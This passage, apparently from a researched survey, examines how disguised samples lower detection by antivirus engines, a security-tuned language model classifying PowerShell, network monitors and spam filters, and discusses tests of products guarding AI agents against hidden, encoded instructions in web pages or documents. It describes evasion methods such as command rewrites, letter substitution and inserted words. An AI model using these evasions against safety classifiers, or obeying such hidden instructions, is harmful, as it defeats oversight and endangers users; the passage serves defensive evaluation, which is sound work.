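An engine can also run a packed app and observe what it does after it unpacks itself. Meng and colleagues tested this with apps that contained no malware but downloaded it when launched. Over seven days, only Ikarus flagged them. Senders can also alter a program's visible behaviour. In *FEEBO*, Banescu, Wüchner and colleagues (2015) made 100 malicious programs send extra requests to the operating system or delay some of their usual ones. As the number of changes grew, classifiers that looked for characteristic sequences of requests detected fewer of the programs, and detection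 fell further for those that looked for longer sequences. This is similar to the result for whole-virus signatures, where a more specific pattern was also easier to break.

### A language model trained for security work

Learned detectors can develop the same weakness without anyone writing a signature. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) examined two language models that classify scripts in PowerShell, a Microsoft language that administrators use to manage computers. One was Meta's general model Llama 3.1 8B. The other was Foundation-Sec, whose developers trained the same Llama base further on cybersecurity material. Because the models share an architecture, differences in their verdicts should come from training.

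Foundation-Sec correctly classified every script in a test of 74 matched pairs of undisguised malicious and harmless scripts, while Llama classified 95.3% correctly. The difference came from Llama's mistakes on harmless scripts. An evaluator with only this test would have chosen Foundation-Sec.

Fetterman then took malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly and rewrote them in ways that should not change what the scripts do. The rewritten scripts fell into three groups.

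| Type of rewriting | Variants | Misses by Foundation-Sec | Misses by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing commands with equivalent forms | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Assembling commands while the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changing capital letters | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 variants, or about 12%, and Llama missed none. Four rewritings produced 16 of the 19 misses, and each worked on all four scripts on which Fetterman tried it. Most of the other rewritings had no effect. The overall miss rate is less informative than this pattern, because testing more ineffective rewritings would have lowered the rate without hindering a sender who knew the four effective ones.

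Fetterman describes the misses as specific counterexamples and cautions against using them to estimate how often evasion would succeed in practice. Even if the scripts were a random sample, four successes in four attempts would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 100% for the success rate. The comparison with Llama is stronger evidence, because both models received the same 153 variants.

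Foundation-Sec had apparently learned in training to associate certain command names with malicious scripts. Fetterman traced the model's internal calculations and found that, in the successful evasions he examined, the internal signs that a script was malicious were still present, but later processing reversed their effect on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had looked for a similar gap between content and verdict in guardrail models and found only a small one.

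When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script by its overall purpose, it caught all the variants in one group that it had previously missed, but its misses on 43 of the variants with altered capitals rose from 5 to 12. Its perfect score on ordinary scripts came from a test with this same instruction, so a prompt can give excellent results on plain scripts while making detection of some disguised ones worse.

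Fetterman proposes a check that doesn't require disguised scripts. The tester removes the influence of a command's name from ordinary malicious scripts and observes how each model's confidence changes. For one of seven groups of commands, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, as expected, but Foundation-Sec became more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed all four variants that used a shorter name for that command. However, the check did not flag another command and its abbreviation, which account for 13 of the 19 misses. The check may help testers decide where to look first, but it can't replace tests on the variants.

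### Does the disguised copy still work?

All of these results depend on whether the variants still do what the originals did. If a variant is broken, a scanner that passes it has made no mistake, and a scanner that flags it hasn't detected working malware. Broken variants can therefore make the measured detection rate too low or too high.

Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 100 variants, and 20 of the 100 no longer work. If it flagged all 20 broken variants, it caught 40 of the 80 working ones, or 50%. If it flagged none of the 20, it caught 60 of the 80, or 75%. The reported rate of 60% could therefore be up to 10 points too high or 15 points too low.

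Broken variants can be very common when a transformation is drastic. In one part of their study, Meng and colleagues removed groups of functions from 150 malicious apps to find out which parts had triggered the engines. They tested the resulting 891 apps with a tool that sends random taps and other input, and only 21 ran much like their originals. The other 870 apps are still useful for finding triggers, but it would be a serious error to count them as successful evasions when an engine doesn't flag them.

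Meng and colleagues also removed all the main program code from malicious apps. The number of engines that flagged the apps fell by 58.1% on average, so roughly two in five of the original alarms remained. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because some apps may still have contained harmful material in other files.

Testers have checked with varying thoroughness that the disguised copies still work. Christodorescu and Jha chose transformations that preserve behaviour by construction. Fetterman checked that the rewritten scripts were valid PowerShell, or reviewed them by hand, and confirmed that details such as web addresses and file paths had not changed. Alam and colleagues ran a random selection of their variants on a phone. Morales and colleagues ran all ten of theirs and confirmed that each one infected the device. This is the most convincing check but the hardest to repeat for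 thousands of files.

Dalla Preda and Maggi count a transformation as successful only if it produces a working app. Android's tools catch some failures automatically because they won't build or install an app with certain errors. Those tools can't establish that an app still behaves as before, so the researchers also tested the core functions of some malicious and harmless apps by hand. Harmless apps are useful because a tester can run them safely and knows what they are supposed to do.

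Testers can often limit the error by checking only a sample of the variants. If one variant in twenty were broken, there would be only about a 5% chance that 60 variants chosen at random would all work. A tester who finds that all 60 work can therefore be reasonably confident that no more than about 5% of the whole set is broken. In the example above, with 60 of 100 variants flagged, 5 broken ones would leave the true detection rate between about 58% and 63%. However, the tester has to sample each type of transformation separately, because one faulty transformation can break every variant it produces while the others work.

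## Do the tests that certify security products include disguised samples?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, laboratories that certified virus scanners relied on the WildList, a list of viruses that people had reported from ordinary computers. Joe Wells started the list in 1995, and by 2004 it was updated monthly. According to Christodorescu and Jha, certifiers including ICSA, Checkmark and Virus Bulletin required a scanner to detect 100% of the viruses on a current WildList and at least 90% of the "zoo", a larger collection of known viruses that were no longer spreading or had never left a laboratory.

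A scanner could pass without any ability to recognise variants. If its makers stored an exact fingerprint of every file in both collections, it would score 100% on each but miss any copy with a single changed byte. A scanner that could recognise the same viruses under any disguise would score no higher. Raising the 90% requirement would not have helped, because the zoo also consisted of known files in their known form. The rule did help customers by checking that scanner makers kept up with current outbreaks. But the three scanners in the 2004 study also recognised every original virus, and they still missed many of the disguised copies.

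### Should testers make their own samples?

Testers could close this gap by making variants themselves, but the antivirus industry has argued for decades about whether they should. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security companies and testers founded in 2008, described the dispute in *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), a reissue of an October 2009 text. The paper gives arguments for and against each practice, with rebuttals, and AMTSO endorses neither side.

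Part of the disagreement is about what counts as creating malware. Both sides agree that writing a new malicious program counts, but they disagree about packing existing malware, changing a few of its bytes, or running it through software that scrambles its code. One side holds that malware is defined by what it does, so a packed copy that does nothing new is still the same malware. The other side counts any altered file as a new variant. This second view is strongest for a virus that spreads by copying its own file, since every later copy would carry the alteration.

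The paper's most useful proposal is a controlled comparison. A tester takes samples that a product already detects, packs them with known packing software, and scans them again. If the product now misses them, the packing must be responsible. Christodorescu and Jha used essentially this design. Opponents reply that a tester could get equivalent results by collecting fresh packed samples from the internet and scanning them with an older version of the product.

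The results would not be equivalent for measuring the effect of a disguise. When a product misses a packed sample from the internet, the tester may not have the unpacked original, and without it can't tell whether the product failed because of the packing or because the malware was new to it. Supporters of tester-made samples also point out that finding enough samples made with one particular packer can be impractical.

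Opponents of imitating attackers argue that if attackers are going to pack a piece of malware, the tester can wait and use their version, and if they never do, the tester isn't imitating anyone. Supporters answer that waiting delays the results, which seems a good answer because customers are exposed to the new version during the delay. Opponents have a stronger argument, which is that many attackers use private packing software that testers can't obtain. Variants made with public tools may therefore be easier to detect than what attackers send, and the measured detection rate would be too high.

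A related dispute is whether testers need to create malware to test how well products detect new threats. Supporters say that testers can be sure no signature exists for a sample only if they made it themselves. Opponents say that real malware is plentiful, which they put at over 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009, and that testers can use retrospective tests. These tests freeze a product and its signatures on some date and then run it against malware that appeared later. The rebuttal is that many products now consult their makers' servers during a scan, and testers can't freeze those servers.

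The servers have become more important since then. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 consumer products detected an average of 91.2% of the malware in scans without an internet connection and 96.8% with one. Panda's rate rose from 56.1% to 88.2%. A retrospective test without a connection would therefore measure a weaker product than customers use.

The two sides also disagree about using packers to enlarge a test set. With ten packers, a tester can turn 1,000 samples into 10,000. Opponents object that the copies are functionally equivalent and add no information. They are right if the aim is to count the kinds of malware a product recognises. A tester who treated the copies as 10,000 independent samples could report a margin of error about three times too small. But the copies do add information if the aim is to measure the effect of disguises, because a tester needs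 the verdicts on all ten versions of each sample to calculate a worst-case rate. The tester should then report the test set as 1,000 samples under ten transformations.

Other objections concern side effects. Malware could escape from the laboratory, and a sample that demonstrates a new technique could serve as a guide for criminals. Buying a kit that generates malware puts money into the underground economy. Product makers who receive the missed samples may add signatures for files that no customer will ever encounter. These are reasons to handle samples carefully and keep them private, but they don't make the measurement less valid. Supporters add that if makers fix a weakness early, attackers may never exploit it.

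### What the guidance asks of a test set

AMTSO's general advice favours samples from the field. *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016), which AMTSO first adopted in 2012, describes the ideal source as one that offers real, widespread, recent and varied malware, collected independently of the companies being tested. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), which dates from 2008 and covers tests in which the malware runs, lists four similar criteria: samples should work, differ from one another, matter in practice and be fresh. Fifty variants of one malware family would not count as diverse.

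That last criterion conflicts with a test of disguises, which needs many versions of the same item. However, AMTSO's advice on sample selection allows many samples from one family in tests of malware that changes its own form, and it makes another exception for tests of a product's ability to unpack files. AMTSO acknowledges that testers usually struggle to collect a large and varied set of packed files from the field, and refers them to the paper on creating samples. A test of disguises is therefore compatible with the guidance, but only as a special test with a stated purpose.

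Both documents also require working samples. The 2012 guidance rejects the shortcut of accepting a sample if several antivirus products flag it, because products sometimes flag broken files and copy each other's mistakes. In a test of disguised samples, the shortcut would also discard every variant that the products miss, and those are the variants the tester is looking for.

A product that can't unpack a disguised file during a scan may still protect the user by stopping the program after it has unpacked itself and begun to act. AMTSO notes that differences in unpacking ability would influence a test based on scanning alone but may not matter when the test runs the samples.

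### Protection now and protection after attackers adapt

The best argument for using only samples from the field is that they measure the protection customers get now, against the malware criminals are currently sending and in roughly the proportions they send it. A laboratory can invent any number of variants, but it can't know how often customers would encounter each one. Field collections also include many samples that attackers have disguised, because most malware already used packers in 2009, according to AMTSO's paper on creating samples.

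A field test measures roughly the average detection rate over the disguises that attackers currently use. It gives little information about the worst-case rate, which matters more once attackers adapt to a particular product.

AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing Protection Against Targeted Attacks* (2016) concludes that it is "fairly unrevealing" to run a set of common attacks against several products and count the blocks. It gives the example of a company that uses product X and is broken into by attackers. Even if product Y could have blocked every technique they used, the company would not necessarily have been safer with Y, because the attackers would probably have designed a different attack to get around it.

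This reply also undermines any fixed set of disguises made by a tester, because those disguises don't adapt to the product either. AMTSO suggests grouping attack methods by the skill, time or resources they require and rating a product higher if defeating it takes more expertise or computing power. Such a rating comes closer to measuring the difficulty an adapting attacker faces, but it depends on who carries out the attacks. AMTSO warns that a test with a live attacker may end up measuring that person's skill.

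Customers have reason to want both kinds of test. A field test is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a product for a home computer, who mostly faces mass-produced malware that its senders didn't design to evade that product. The same test is a much weaker guide for a company that expects attackers to target it specifically.

### How the main antivirus tests work in 2026

AV-Comparatives' Malware Protection Test of March 2026 is a field test. The laboratory used 10,000 malicious files, chosen with the help of data on which malware was reaching customers. Each product first scanned the files, and the testers then ran whatever it had not detected. A product failed a case if it didn't prevent or reverse all the changes that the malware made. Some products ask the user what to do, so the laboratory uses a formula that gives half credit when the wrong answer would let the malware change the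 system:

protection rate = percentage blocked + ½ × percentage that depends on the user

If a product blocked 9,900 files, left 60 for the user to decide and failed on 40, its rate would be 99.0% plus half of 0.6%, or 99.3%. In March 2026 no case depended on the user, and the 20 products scored between 99.09% and 99.98%.

The laboratory doesn't make disguised copies for this test. It groups variants of the same malware into clusters so that no single piece dominates the set. This makes sense for a field test, but it removes information about variants. Suppose a family has 100 variants and a product detects 60 of them. If the test includes only one variant, the product either passes or fails on that family, and the report can't show that it misses 40% of the variants. Choosing variants at random would still give a fair average over many families, but it wouldn't show anything about the worst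 case.

Since 2026, AV-Comparatives has also started with slightly more than 10,000 files and then removed some that every product detected, beginning with the oldest. This removes no misses, so detection rates fall slightly. Trend Micro's product missed 91 files, which gives a rate of 99.09% on 10,000 files. If the laboratory had started with 10,500 files, a number chosen here for illustration, and kept them all, the same 91 misses would have given 99.13%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points is as large as some of the gaps between the leading products.

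False alarms also affect the awards. F-Secure and TotalAV tied for the highest protection rate at 99.98%, but each received the second-highest award because it flagged 19 harmless files. Microsoft's product scored 99.93% with three false alarms and received the highest award.

AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) reports a second test, which used 200 malicious web addresses found in February and March. The laboratory removed duplicates, including the same malware at a different address. It cautions that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in the test.

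AVLab, a Polish foundation, runs a similar test using malware that has attacked its honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract malware), according to AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026). In January 2026 AVLab raised its pass mark from 99% to 99.6%, according to its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026). A product can now miss at most 4 samples in 1,000 instead of 10. Like the WildList rule, this sets a very high standard for malware already in circulation, but it doesn't show how a product would handle new disguises of that malware.

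### Disguised attacks in a test of their own

AV-Comparatives builds disguised attacks but uses them in a separate test. For the *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), its staff prepared 15 attacks by hand, drawing on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. The attacks hide malicious code by encoding or encrypting it, among other methods. Each tries to open a connection that would let the attacker control the computer. A product gets one point for each attack that fails to open a stable connection, for a maximum of 15. Because it can get the point without raising an alert, the total measures protection rather than detection rate.

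Eight products took part. Bitdefender and ESET scored 15 (100%), Avira scored 12 (80%), and the other five scored 13. The lowest score is below the rates in the field test, which were above 99%. None of the products blocked legitimate activity in the false alarm test.

The disguises may not explain the difference, because the 15 attacks also differ from the field samples in how they reach the computer and what they do there. AV-Comparatives reports no results for undisguised versions of the same attacks, so nobody can isolate the effect of the disguises.

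Fifteen attacks are also too few to distinguish products with similar scores. If the attacks were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 60% to 98% for a score of 13 and about 78% to 100% for a score of 15. The testers designed the attacks themselves, so these intervals are only a rough guide. AV-Comparatives gives its highest award for 13 to 15 points and the next one for 9 to 12. Avira received the lower award because of a single attack.

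The tested products may also be better than average, because makers of products in AV-Comparatives' main series could opt out before the test began. AV-Comparatives describes the participants as the ones confident enough to be tested in public. It requires only 5 points out of 15 for the lowest award because, in its experience, many consumer products don't protect effectively against such attacks. In the Malware Protection Test, by contrast, Trend Micro's product received only the basic "Tested" label with a rate of 99.09%.

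AV-TEST, a German laboratory, has a test with the same name. *Advanced testing confronting malware lurking in seemingly harmless software* describes how it tested 19 products for home and business users in September and October 2025. Another report in the series, *ATP test for stealthy malware lurking on Windows systems*, covers 10 attacks and describes the test as checking whether products can cope with malware that hides in apparently harmless processes. SE Labs, in Britain, mixes the two approaches. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) describes a test that combined public threats with targeted attacks based on well-established techniques.

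| Test | Source of the samples | How a disguised sample counts |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, Malware Protection | 10,000 files from the field | As one file in 10,000, if an attacker had disguised it |
| AV-Comparatives, Real-World Protection | 200 malicious web addresses | As one case in 200, if an attacker had disguised it |
| AVLab, In-the-Wild | Attacks on decoy systems | Towards the 99.6% pass mark |
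| AV-Comparatives, Advanced Threat Protection | 15 attacks made by the testers | As one point out of 15, in a separate and optional test |

AV-Comparatives says its Advanced Threat Protection Test should supplement the two field tests. The main percentages therefore include disguised malware only if attackers had already spread it.

### Evasion scores for network products

Disguise has been more prominent in tests of network security products, where NSS Labs and its successor CyberRatings treat evasions as a separate category. This approach reflects a problem that Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998, when they showed that a monitor and its target can reconstruct the same traffic differently.

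A separate category leaves the question of how to combine its result with the ordinary blocking rate. Suppose a firewall blocks 980 of 1,000 undisguised attacks and correctly handles 19 of 20 evasion techniques. Its two scores are 98% and 95%. There are at least three ways to summarise them:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two scores | (98% + 95%) ÷ 2 | 96.5% |
| Multiply the two scores | 0.98 × 0.95 | 93.1% |
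| Assume the attacker uses the technique that works | every attack gets through | 0% |

An average lets a good score on plain attacks compensate for poor handling of evasions. A firewall that blocked every plain attack but failed on all 20 evasion techniques would still score 50%. Multiplying the two scores would give it zero. The product is also the expected blocking rate if attackers choose among the 20 techniques at random and a technique's success doesn't depend on the attack it hides.

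The third calculation applies to an attacker who knows which technique works. Many network evasions change how a message is divided or delivered, so one successful technique may carry any attack. Such an attacker needs only the missing 5%, even though the 95% figure makes the firewall look nearly complete. A list of the techniques the firewall missed is therefore more useful than any of the totals, both to the maker and to a customer checking whether an update has fixed the problem.

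### Encoded instructions to AI agents

AMTSO has since returned to tester-made samples for a newer kind of product, which protects AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model can use tools, for example to read files or send messages. Attackers can hide instructions to the model in a web page or document that the agent reads, and these products try to detect those instructions. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists its guidelines for testing such products as adopted on 2 September 2026, and the papers from 2008, 2009 and 2012 as archived.

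The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) lists encoded instructions as a hiding technique. It allows attack scenarios from public sources, researchers and the testers themselves, provided the tester documents the source and purpose of each. The 2009 paper left open whether testers should use samples they made themselves.

Under the draft, a scenario normally counts as valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment with the security product absent or switched off. If the agent can't decode an encoded instruction, and so never acts on it, the tester shouldn't record a missed detection. Under the draft, testers should also keep the model's own refusals separate from the product's results. Suppose a tester runs 100 encoded instructions that the unprotected agent would normally carry out. With the product switched on, it stops 60, the model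 refuses 25, and 15 succeed. The product's prevention rate is 60%, although only 15% of the attacks caused harm.

Language models don't always respond the same way, so the draft recommends repeating runs where this affects the outcome and reporting how the results vary. It also recommends reporting false alarms separately, broken down by type of work where useful. But it doesn't recommend running each instruction in both plain and encoded form, so a laboratory could follow the draft closely and still be unable to say how much of a product's miss rate was due to the encoding.

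## How has spam filtering measured the effect of disguised text?

A spammer has to alter an advertisement enough to get it past a filter while keeping it understandable to a stranger who glances at it for a few seconds. Researchers have measured the effect of such disguises on filters mainly by replaying old mail through a filter in the order it arrived or by modeling a spammer who responds to the filter.

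### What the recipient can still read

The simplest disguise breaks up a telltale word with dots or other marks, as "lunch" might be written "l.u.n.c.h". A less visible one replaces letters with characters from another alphabet that look the same on screen. Most readers cannot tell a Latin "a" from a Cyrillic one, but computers store them as different characters.

Spammers can also hide text from the recipient, for example by making it white on a white background. They do this with HTML, the markup language that specifies how a mail program displays a message. The words a filter extracts from the HTML source can therefore differ from the words the recipient sees, much like the mismatch between the monitor and the target machine in Ptacek and Newsham's work on networks.

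A dot or two barely slows a reader down, but heavy visible garbling makes a spammer's offer hard to follow and obviously dubious. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) points out that hidden text avoids this problem because the recipient sees the same message as before. But text in the background colour still takes up space on the screen, so senders often shrink it as well.

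Disguising text can also help a filter identify spam. According to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), some filters strip out stray punctuation and meaningless HTML tags before scanning a message, then treat them as further evidence of spam.

### Replaying real mail

From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, included a Spam Track. Cormack and Lynam (2005) describe its method in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. The test software gives a filter one message at a time, in chronological order. The filter returns a verdict, spam or "ham" (legitimate mail), and a score for how likely the message is to be spam. The software then gives the filter the correct answer, as decided by human judges, which it can learn from before the next message.

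A filter's verdicts give a miss rate for spam and a false alarm rate for legitimate mail (ham). Its scores give a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Once a filter has finished learning, neither the error rates nor the curve depends on how much of the mail is spam. This is useful because that proportion can change quickly. In one mailbox that Fawcett discusses, it ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

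*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that in the track's first year, the organisers tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages. They aimed to provide a laboratory setting for controlled experiments rather than to find the best product.

Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, says that giving the filter the correct label after every message simulates an idealised user. The 2006 track therefore added tests with delayed feedback, and others in which the filter had to select the messages whose labels it would receive. For 2007, Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, released all 75,419 messages that one mail server received between 8 April and 6 July. In one version of the test, the filter gets feedback on the first 10,000 messages and classifies the other 65,419 without any.

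The type of feedback a filter receives can greatly affect how much disguised mail it detects. Suppose spammers send 500 messages with a new disguise. A filter that misses the first five and then learns the disguise from feedback detects 99% of them. Without feedback, the same filter might miss all 500.

A replay test has much the same limits as an antivirus field test. It includes the disguises spammers were using at the time, but it can't isolate their effect without a plain copy of each disguised message. If a filter does worse in June than in April, the spammers may have changed their disguises, or they may be advertising different products.

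Because the messages are recorded, spammers also can't adapt them to the filter. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) describes plans for a 24-hour test on live mail, again with simulated feedback. Live mail would contain the latest disguises, but spammers would have little chance in a day to learn how the tested filters work and adapt to them.

### A spammer who responds to the filter

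*Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) argues that a spam classifier's performance can drop quickly after deployment as spammers learn to defeat it. This breaks an assumption of most methods for learning from data, that the data don't depend on what the analyst does. At the time, the only remedy was to rebuild the classifier repeatedly by hand.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead treated classification as a game between the filter and the spammer. Their example was naive Bayes, a method that many spam filters used. It adds up a weight for each word *w* in a message:

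score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + sum over words of log [P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | ham)]

A word that is 20 times as common in spam as in ham adds about 3.0 to the score (using natural logarithms). A word that is 4.5 times as common in ham as in spam subtracts about 1.5, so two such ham words cancel one such spam word.

In the game, the spammer looks for the easiest changes that would get a message past the filter. The filter's designer predicts those changes and adjusts the filter to treat a message as suspect if it looks legitimate only because of a few easy changes. In experiments on spam, the adjusted filter could greatly outperform ordinary naive Bayes. But the spammer in this model responds only to the ordinary filter, and the game ends after one exchange, so the result doesn't show how well the adjusted filter would do once spammers had studied it too.

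The model also gives the spammer perfect knowledge of the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider unrealistic. They ask how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. In their simplest version, the cost of sending a message *x* in place of the spammer's preferred message *x*ᴬ is

*a*(*x*) = sum over features *i* of *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᴬᵢ|

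where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. If adding an ordinary word costs 1 and garbling the product's name costs 10, the spammer would rather add up to nine words than touch the name. A filter is vulnerable in practice if a spammer can find a cheap message that it passes without needing an enormous number of tests.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek added words typical of legitimate mail to spam that naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters had been blocking. A relatively small number of easily identified words let about half of the blocked spam through, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025). For example, a filter that had been catching 90% of spam would then catch only about 45%.

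Accounts of this study disagree about whether the spammer needs feedback from the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that random or common words did not work against naive Bayes when the spammer had no feedback. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) reports that naive Bayes was extremely vulnerable with or without it. Under the formula, both could be right. Words that are common in all English text appear about equally often in spam and ham, so their weights are close to zero. But a spammer may be able to guess, without testing, some of the words that are much more common in ham, which have large negative weights.

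The programmer Paul Graham doubted that spammers could guess enough of the words that make an email look legitimate to a filter. According to Bhowmick and Hazarika, he argued that the most useful words are personal, such as the names of a recipient's friends, and spammers can't know them. His argument is strong for a filter trained on one person's mail, but weaker for one that millions of people share. The filter's design also matters. In Wittel and Wu's tests (*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, 2004), adding random dictionary words worked against the open-source filter SpamBayes, and adding common words worked even better. Neither method worked against CRM114, another open-source filter.

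The filter can't reverse the addition of words because it can't identify which ones to delete. The telltale words also remain undisguised, and the filter still counts them, but the added words outweigh them. The figure of about half therefore doesn't estimate the loss from broken words or look-alike letters, but it does show how much an easy change can achieve when the spammer chooses it with the filter in mind.

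Frequent retraining reduced the effect of added words in Lowd and Meek's study. But a filter that trains on spam full of innocent words can learn to treat those words as signs of spam and then flag more legitimate mail, as happened in an experiment described in Virus Bulletin. The experimenters suggested giving words that spammers can easily guess a neutral spam probability of 0.5, so that they wouldn't make a message look more or less like spam.

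### Look-alike letters, before and after retraining

Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020), in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*, tested look-alike letters on 1,500 spam and 3,672 ham emails, most of which they used for training. They replaced seven Latin letters with Cyrillic counterparts and trained four standard kinds of classifier under three conditions:

| Letters replaced in | Result for all four classifiers |
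|---|---|
| Neither the training set nor the test set | All measures close to 100% |
| The test set only | Accuracy and recall fell by about half, and precision by about 20% |
| Both sets | All measures close to 100% |

The middle row is weaker evidence that spam gets through than it appears. The researchers replaced letters in every test email, including the ham, and most of the errors were ham emails that the classifiers flagged as spam. Real correspondents rarely mix alphabets within a word, so a filter in use would encounter the substitution mostly in spam. The paper's direct evidence of evasion is a single email, which a Microsoft business mail service flagged in its original form but delivered to the inbox after the substitution.

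The design almost guarantees the recovery in the last row. The classifiers received a list of which words each email contained, with no other information about spelling. If the researchers replaced the same letters everywhere, each word got one new spelling, and the classifiers faced the original problem with different labels for the words. They should therefore have done about as well as before.

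Retraining can therefore restore performance against a consistent disguise if the filter's makers already have examples of it. The experiment doesn't test a disguise that was missing from the training data. That would require a fourth condition, such as training on Cyrillic substitutes and testing on letters from another alphabet. The researchers mention multiple alphabets as future work. Developers who train AI safety classifiers on transformed examples also need to test them on transformations that were left out of training.

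Inconsistent substitution would also be harder to learn. If a sender can either replace or keep each of six letters in a word, the word has 64 possible spellings, and the training data may contain only a few of them. Sokolov and colleagues suggest another defence: detect the language of an email and convert every letter to that language's alphabet before classifying the email. This doesn't depend on having seen each spelling.

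A filter trained only on substituted mail would probably also fail on ordinary mail, because it would not recognise many of the words. Its makers would have to train it on both forms and check the detection and false alarm rates on each.

### How disguises come and go

Fawcett writes that early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple filters could easily catch. When filters began checking the body of a message for suspicious words, spammers started breaking those words up. They added common words and nonsense after filters turned to word statistics. Fawcett expected this to continue, since spammers have a strong interest in making spam look like legitimate mail.

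The content of spam also changes for reasons other than disguise. In April 2003, a wave of spam advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon ended, and few of the words specific to it remained useful for detection. Fawcett found constant, seasonal and sudden patterns mixed together in a year of spam. This mixture is one reason a fall in the detection rate over time is hard to attribute to disguises.

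Bhowmick and Hazarika, who refer to a detailed study of HTML disguises by Pu and Webb (2006), say that retraining filters worked well enough that spammers abandoned one technique for another. A filter's detection rate on last year's disguises may therefore look high partly because few spammers still use them.

Some disguises last much longer. Betts and colleagues studied an archive of spam that decoy addresses received between 2003 and 2018. For each email, they extracted the words in the HTML source and compared them with the words a recipient would see. To get the second list, they displayed the email in a browser, took a screenshot and ran text recognition on it. They measured the difference between the two lists with the Jaccard distance:

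distance = 1 − (number of words in both lists / number of words in either list)

If the recipient sees ten different words and the source contains those plus ten hidden ones, the distance is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. If an email has 100 different words and hidden characters split one of them into two new fragments, the distance is only 1 − 99/102, or about 0.03. This is below the average of 0.07 for the emails without hidden text, so an automatic check based on this measure alone could easily miss a broken word.

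The researchers therefore examined 984 emails by hand and found hidden content in 370, or 37.6%. An email could contain more than one type:

| Hidden content | Emails |
|---|---|
| Whole passages added | 214 |
| Characters inserted into suspicious words | 186 |
| Single words inserted into sentences | 23 |

Single inserted words disappeared from the sample after 2011. Betts and colleagues suggest that this method either didn't work well or took too much effort, because the spammer had to fit each word to its sentence. Spammers kept using tiny text and text in the background colour throughout the period.

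The 37.6% isn't an estimate of how much spam contains hidden text, because the researchers deliberately sampled across years, email lengths and Jaccard distances. They also excluded emails without HTML, emails that load images from the web and emails in languages other than English. They didn't run a filter on the sample, so the study shows which disguises senders used but not whether those disguises got past filters.

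### Which words the spammer changes

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared different ways of changing the text of emails on six neural-network spam filters. For the results below, they trained the filters on legitimate mail from Enron employees and on spam from other sources. They used scores from one of the filters, a recurrent network called an LSTM, to select 3% of the words. They then replaced those words with synonyms, inserted random letters into them, or replaced them with a marker for an unknown word.

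| Filter | Accuracy on unchanged mail | Synonyms | Inserted letters | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| DistilBERT (a small pre-trained language model) | 97.3% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 55.4% |

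The unknown-word marker is a reasonable stand-in for any disguise that a person can read and a filter can't, such as look-alike letters. No spammer would use the marker itself, because it makes a message less readable. Two of the six filters scored close to 50%. A filter that always gave the same answer would score about the same, because the test set was split almost evenly between spam and ham.

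The choice of words mattered as much as the type of change. Inserted letters lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 64.4% when the researchers chose words by the spam probability the LSTM gave each word on its own, but only to 96.1% when they chose words by how much replacing each one changed the LSTM's prediction for the whole message. A test that garbles arbitrary words could therefore make a filter look much more robust than it would be against a spammer who knows which words to target.

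These figures are accuracies, not detection rates. Calculating a detection rate from the tables would be risky, because the researchers altered ham as well as spam, and their labels for the two kinds of error conflict with their explanation of them. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the filters can handle paraphrase, since many of the selected words had no synonym and were left unchanged.

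The altered emails may also have been hard to read. At the level of change used for the table, inserting letters turned the sample word "localhost" into "loscahblhost". Many recipients could probably work out one such word, but a message whose most important words were all this garbled would be a poor advertisement. The researchers did not have recipients read the altered emails, so some of the measured loss may come from messages too garbled to sell anything.

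In a final test, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 ordinary emails. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, and the other five filters between 32% and 46%, which is worse than guessing. The emails were new messages, not disguised copies, so there were no originals to compare them with. The low scores may reflect differences between Enron-era email and text from a modern language model more than any attempt at disguise.

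## How far do the detection rates of AI safety classifiers fall?

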